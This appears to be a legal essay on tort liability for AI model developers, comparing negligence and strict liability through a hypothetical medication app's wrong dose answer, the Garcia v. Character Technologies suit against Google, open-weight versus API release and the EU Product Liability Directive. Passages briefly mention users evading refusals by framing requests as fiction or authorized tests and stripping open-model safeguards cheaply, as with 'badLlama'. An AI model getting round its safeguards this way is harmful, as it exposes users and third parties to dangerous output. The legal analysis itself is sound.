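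Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathize much with a developer that argued nobody could have controlled its model. But a model that helps millions of people and occasionally gives a fatal answer is not too harmful for anyone to use, so releasing it would not be a breach under *Lance*. If nobody knows how to remove the remaining errors, releasing it may well be reasonable, and then only strict liability would compensate the victims.

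### Ramakrishnan's objections to strict liability

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. In his example, which is close to the medication app, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for the public. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the information was unjustified.

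Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should reward public benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan thinks this doesn't address the problem, because even a heavily subsidized developer would save money by making its model refuse a risky question, unless the subsidy somehow rewarded each useful answer.

The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities is also an awkward fit. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and a more recent Restatement excludes any activity in common usage. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to exceptional capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but that would leave out injuries like one caused by a wrong answer about a weekly pill. Ramakrishnan replies that courts would struggle to draw the line, and that negligence would still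 have to cover more ordinary injuries.

He adds that strict liability works poorly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the cautious release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to be cautious. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the company if it had chosen the cautious release. This is a good argument against strict liability alone but a weaker one against Weil's whole plan, because compulsory insurance and punitive damages for smaller accidents would make the developer pay something before the catastrophe.

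In The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil also discusses how to divide responsibility among the companies that make models, the companies that build applications and the people who use them, with examples such as voice cloning and coding agents. The podcast's published description does not include his answer, and his support for strict liability does not imply a view on section 5.

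### Proving that the missing test mattered

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most directly about causation. A negligence claimant must show that the injury would not have happened if the developer had been careful, not just that the developer was careless and its model caused the injury.

Suppose the developer of the medication app's model never tested it on questions about doses, though a careful developer would have. The patient's family has to show that the test would have exposed the methotrexate error, or at least a pattern of similar errors, and that the developer would then have corrected the model or held it back. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that this will often be very hard because nobody can trace a wrong answer through a model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the family would have to prove only that the model caused the death.

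Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when they would otherwise turn away a whole class of deserving claimants. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, the victim can rarely prove that he would have read and obeyed a warning, so many courts presume that he would have. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose, went further. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor went overboard, and the captain did not turn the ship around to look for him. By then, nobody had seen the man for over five hours. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although the man might well have been dead already.

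On this reasoning, the family could reach a jury by proving that the developer skipped the test and that the model then made the kind of error the test was meant to find. But Ramakrishnan himself observes that courts are most lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. A family that relied on his malfunction doctrine would have no such evidence, and would be asking the jury to infer from one wrong answer both that the developer was careless and that greater care would have prevented the death. Weil's objection still largely holds there.

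Ramakrishnan also concedes that a developer that investigates its model's risks creates evidence for claimants, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage the testing that the law should encourage. Bowbeer made the same complaint about component suppliers. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because every test that links a model to an injury would still help the next claimant. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts need to make sure that developers look for dangers before anyone is hurt. In an earlier article, he and two co-authors called tort law a "gap-filler" until such regulation arrives. Weil rejects that description and wants liability to play the central role, because it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they create.

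### What would change for the medication app

In the simplest version of the example, the integrator passes questions to an unaltered model. A negligence claim would let the patient's family avoid arguing over whether software is a product. They could compare the developer's testing with that of other developers. The malfunction doctrine would also help them if the court considered the answer clearly wrong. Telling a patient to take a weekly drug every day probably qualifies, but Ramakrishnan would not treat a plausible but mistaken diagnosis the same way. The family would still have to show that the error came from the model rather than from the integrator's instructions or drug table. A general rule of strict liability would spare them the dispute about testing, but a rule limited to exceptional capabilities would not help them.

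If the integrator switched off a working filter, negligence would probably lead to the same result as section 5. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. The developer of the medication app's model would likewise risk liability if it kept supplying the model knowing that this integrator was removing filters in response to complaints. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer could be liable even if it knew nothing, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for rejecting such a rule.

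If the developer's engineers tuned the model for the app, the family would not need to prove that this was substantial participation. The jury would consider the engineers' work when deciding what the developer knew and could have prevented. Engineers who trained the model on drug questions should have checked its answers about doses, while those who only made it reply faster had less reason to.

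Component status matters less under negligence, where a supplier's distance from the finished product bears on how much care it should have taken but does not by itself defeat the claim. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to hold, as he says some in the industry do, that developers should never be liable for what others do with their models. He cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argues that liability should attach to specific applications rather than the underlying models.

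A judge who found section 5 persuasive could still reach much the same result as the component rule in a negligence case, by ruling that the medication app's developer owed the patient no duty of care. Judges can make such a ruling for a whole class of defendants before a case reaches the jury. As Ramakrishnan notes, the California Supreme Court in *O'Neil* rejected negligence as well as strict liability, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against the dangers of every product that someone might use with theirs. He believes this concern applies even more strongly to foundation models, since they have so many uses, and he accepts that judges may need to dismiss some claims early.

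## Where the positions part: control, foreseeability and form of release

Whichever rule applies, a court has to decide how much influence the developer had over the finished product and what harm the developer should have expected. Both answers depend partly on how the developer released the model, since a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still monitor and change it. The dispute over influence has already reached court in the Florida case about the Character.AI app.

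### Google's part in Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after ten months of conversations with chatbot characters on an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. By her account, the founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. They left that November to run their own company. Google later supplied it with computing power, and in 2024 licensed its model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

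Google argued that Garcia had not alleged that any proprietary Google part went into the app, or that Google had substantially participated in integrating one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the component claim go ahead because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. In the court's view, Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. The same court had ruled in *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010) that drug companies do not supply a component to a generic manufacturer that copies their label.

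The court relied on Google's cloud service in assessing whether Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. Garcia alleged that Google's chips powered the company's model and that without them the app "wouldn't be a product." The court thought this considerable involvement supported her claim. It contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. That supplier had not substantially participated in integrating the seats, because manufacturers design most components to work inside a finished product.

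The contrast is hard to follow, because a company that helps design the seats for a particular car seems to have more say over the car than a chip supplier has over a chatbot's personality. Garcia's allegation shows that Character Technologies depended on Google, but a factory also depends on its electricity supplier, which doesn't control what the factory makes. When the court considered whether Google had aided and abetted the company, it mentioned a more relevant fact, that Google had tailored its services to the company's specific needs. But the alleged defect was that the characters seemed too human, and tailoring a computing service need not affect how a character talks.

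In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman worries that the ruling could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for other companies' products. Developers might then stop letting anyone build on their models. That reading is too broad, because the court required more than supply. Character Technologies also ran its own model, allegedly derived from Google's work, so the ruling settles little about an integrator that simply pays for API access to a model on its developer's servers.

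Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, draws the narrower lesson that the suppliers at risk are those that customize their models or design products jointly with customers. She suggests that a supplier could require safety tests or content filters before a customer puts its model into a consumer product. This is sensible advice, but under section 5, a developer that reviews the medication app and insists on changes comes closer to participating in its design, even as it makes the app safer. Standard conditions for all customers should not count as participation, because they do not fit the model to one product, but a detailed review of a single app might. Under negligence, by contrast, a developer that knew the app was dangerous could be at fault for failing to intervene.

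The judge ruled only on Garcia's pleadings and had to accept her allegations as true. Google disputed them. A spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google did not create the app "or any component part of it." Goldman expected that evidence could change the result later, for instance if it showed that Google or Character Technologies had dealt with the safety concerns after 2021.

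No court weighed that evidence. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a January 7, 2026 filing showed Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That leaves one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts do not have to follow. It is unclear whether any other court has since applied section 5 to a model.

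### What a developer can foresee

Nobody can foresee every use of a general model. Ramakrishnan points out that the maker of a narrow model, such as one that drives a car, has to consider the dangers of only one field. A foundation model's developer faces a vast range of possible uses and alterations. The developer would nearly always win if the law required it to foresee the particular accident, and nearly always lose if foreseeing that someone would get hurt somehow were enough for liability.

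The Florida court set a fairly low standard for foreseeability. In Florida, a defendant owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" that it can control. As Sayidali explains, a developer has to anticipate the kinds of harm that a humanlike, engaging chatbot might do to children, but not the exact sequence of events that led to one teenager's death. Garcia could also cite specific warnings from Google's own employees, who had written that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Other states have stricter tests for foreseeability, so the same facts could lead to a different result there.

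At this level of generality, the developer of the medication app's model could hardly deny that a wrong dose was foreseeable. But a court that relied on foreseeability alone would hold developers liable for too much. A similar worry led the U.S. Supreme Court to reject a pure foreseeability rule in *DeVries*. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer could have foreseen that some students would become thieves, yet it seems wrong to hold it liable simply for releasing a model that teaches well. Courts have similarly declined to require car dealers to check that their customers have valid licenses, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

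A developer's argument that its model has too many uses to foresee is much stronger in the case of the programming tutor than in that of the medication app. The tutor did what it was supposed to do and a criminal misused the result, so the developer would have had to predict what strangers would do with correct information. The medication app's model gave a false answer to an ordinary question, and a developer only has to know its own model's weaknesses to expect wrong doses.

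### Sand, steel and sentences

This difference also limits the comparison with raw materials. If a mill sells sound steel and an engineer uses too little of it in a bridge, the mill has no part in the decision that makes the bridge collapse. But when a patient asks the medication app about methotrexate, the model generates the fatal answer, and the integrator may have only passed the question along.

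The developer can also influence such answers in advance, with control that Ramakrishnan describes as imperfect but substantial. Developers train a model on examples of good responses and write principles of behavior that help generate more training data. They can therefore train a model to refuse certain requests, whereas a steel mill cannot make steel that is impossible to use in a badly designed bridge.

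Users can get around a model's refusals by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorized safety test, and its safeguards may weaken over a long conversation. Refusing every question about drug doses would also block pharmacists who need the answers. One solution is to verify users' professional identity and answer dose questions only for those who pass. The developer can do this if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot enforce the check once anyone can download the model.

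The comparison with steel works better when the buyer's changes cause the harm. If an integrator trains a sound model on a faulty drug table, the integrator's role is like the engineer's. A court should therefore determine what caused the wrong answer before deciding how closely the developer resembles a supplier of raw materials.

### Two versions of the medication app

If a pharmacist notices the methotrexate error before anyone dies and reports it to the integrator and the developer, the developer's options depend on how it released the model.

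In one version of the app, the integrator uses the model through an API. The developer can search its logs for similar answers and correct the model for every app at once. Until the correction is ready, it can block questions about doses. It can also cut off an integrator that ignores its warnings. It keeps control of versions that integrators have fine-tuned through the API, because those stay on its servers too. Ramakrishnan calls these protections decidedly imperfect but still substantial, and some companies may not have the staff to monitor their customers well.

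In the other version, the developer has made an open-weight release, publishing the model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter a copy. The integrator has downloaded one, and the developer may never have heard of the app. The developer can publish a correction and a warning, but it cannot make anyone install the correction, take back old copies or stop people from removing safeguards. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) mention "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without the original safeguards, and write that a determined person can remove such protections for less than $200. Even a careful integrator that lacks the training data may be unable to repair a deep flaw and may have to ask the original developer for help.

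An API developer therefore has more opportunities to be careless. It might ignore the pharmacist's report or fail to read its logs. The open-weight developer makes one large decision, whether to release the model and in what condition, and can do little afterwards except warn people. Under section 5, both developers are liable if the model was defective when they supplied it. But the open-weight developer is less likely to have participated in the integration, so subsection (b) favors the developer that gives up the most control. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, by contrast, a developer would remain responsible despite a change that it knew its release would enable.

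The two kinds of release also leave different evidence. With API access, the developer's logs may record the model's exact inputs and outputs, but the patient's family has to get them from the company it is suing. With open weights, the family's expert can download the original model and test it without the developer's help.

Open weights have safety benefits that a court applying negligence should take into account. Independent researchers can study a model's inner workings, which API access usually does not allow. A hospital can also run the model on its own machines, whereas fine-tuning through a company's API can mean putting sensitive data on that company's servers. A developer could compromise by giving the weights only to trusted researchers and companies and offering everyone else the API.

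### Whether giving a model away limits liability

Bryan Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away does not remove the developer's duty to take care, even though an open release may be generous and may benefit many people. Some people assume that such a developer is not liable for what happens next. Choi traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited theory under which charities did not have to pay for the harm they caused. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) had already compared free code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, a donor's charitable motive made no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection.

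Choi's argument responds to a developer that claims complete immunity, but it does not show that products liability covers a model given away for free. The developer's motive matters here because products liability covers only commercial distribution. As Ramakrishnan notes, that can include giving a product away to promote another business. A company might release a model for free because it sells a service that becomes more valuable when more people use the model. Ramakrishnan thinks it is arguable, though not entirely clear, that products liability covers such a release. If the developer had no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply, and neither does section 5, which concerns commercial suppliers. That would leave the medication app patient's family with a negligence claim.

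Courts could close this gap by extending products liability to noncommercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this could also make hobbyists liable. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a free model, builds it into a small application and puts the application online for anyone to use. Products liability normally covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so if the developer is liable for a defect despite having no commercial motive, the hobbyist should be liable too, even if he had no practical way to find it. Courts could make an exception for him, but a series of exceptions would make the law hard to predict. Negligence avoids this problem because courts would judge the developer and the hobbyist separately, by what each could reasonably have done.

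### The reward for being hard to trace

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that American liability law encourages the wrong kind of openness. A developer that publishes powerful weights can say that it supplied them "as is", that it gave up control over their use, and that nobody can build permanent safeguards into something others are free to modify. After the weights spread, victims may be unable to trace a harm to any one company. The kind of release that is hardest to reverse may therefore carry the least legal risk, but a developer that publishes its safety evaluations or operating logs gives claimants records they can use as evidence.

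Some of these defenses would not help much in the medication app case. A license between the developer and the integrator does not bind a patient who never agreed to it. The rule against recovering purely financial losses in tort, another obstacle the article mentions, does not apply when someone has died. The claim that safeguards were impossible is also weaker because the developer chose the form of release that made them impossible. In a negligence case, a jury could consider whether that choice was reasonable.

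Traceability is the more serious problem. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a criminal who used an AI model in a cyberattack. If he used it through an API, the logs may link the attack to the model, but if he ran a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model he used. Developers thus have a reason to release their models for download, even though that is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability does nothing to offset this incentive, whereas under negligence a developer also has to fear that a jury will find the riskier release careless.

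That offset is smaller than it looks, because victims who cannot identify the model cannot win a negligence case either. The developer therefore risks a jury verdict only when someone can trace the harm to its model. Identifying the model is also difficult mostly in cases of anonymous misuse. A business such as the medication app's integrator is easy to find, and its records should show which model it used.

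Nobel and colleagues would like the law to penalize the reckless release of high-risk components and to protect developers that publish the information others need to check a system's safety. They also consider a duty on users to inquire in proportion to the risk, for example by reading a model's documentation. An integrator that gives medical advice would have to inquire more thoroughly than one that writes party invitations. But they acknowledge that any increase in liability could drive out individuals and small teams, which cannot afford a lawsuit, and leave the field to large companies.

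### The European approach

The European Union has settled some of these questions by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product, so courts there do not have to decide whether it is one. The maker of a defective component is liable without proof of fault if the component was integrated within the control of the finished product's manufacturer and made the product defective. This rule resembles subsection (a) of section 5. The component maker is not liable if it shows that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

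Under the directive, control includes authorizing someone else to integrate a component or modify a product, and being able to supply software updates. A manufacturer normally has a defense if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defense if the defect results from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within its control. The API developer in the medication example would therefore remain responsible for leaving the methotrexate error uncorrected. An open-weight developer that cannot update the integrator's copy would have a better defense for defects that appear later, but would still be liable for those present at release.

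The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not liable under the directive. This exclusion partly answers Nobel and colleagues, who object that the directive's broad term "economic operators" does not distinguish pre-commercial developers from commercial manufacturers.

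Large companies may not benefit from the exclusion. A free release that promotes a company's other business could well count as commercial activity, and some open-weight models may not be open-source software. Nobel and colleagues explain that the license for Meta's Llama 3.2 prohibits certain uses and excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and that both restrictions conflict with the software industry's usual definition of open source.
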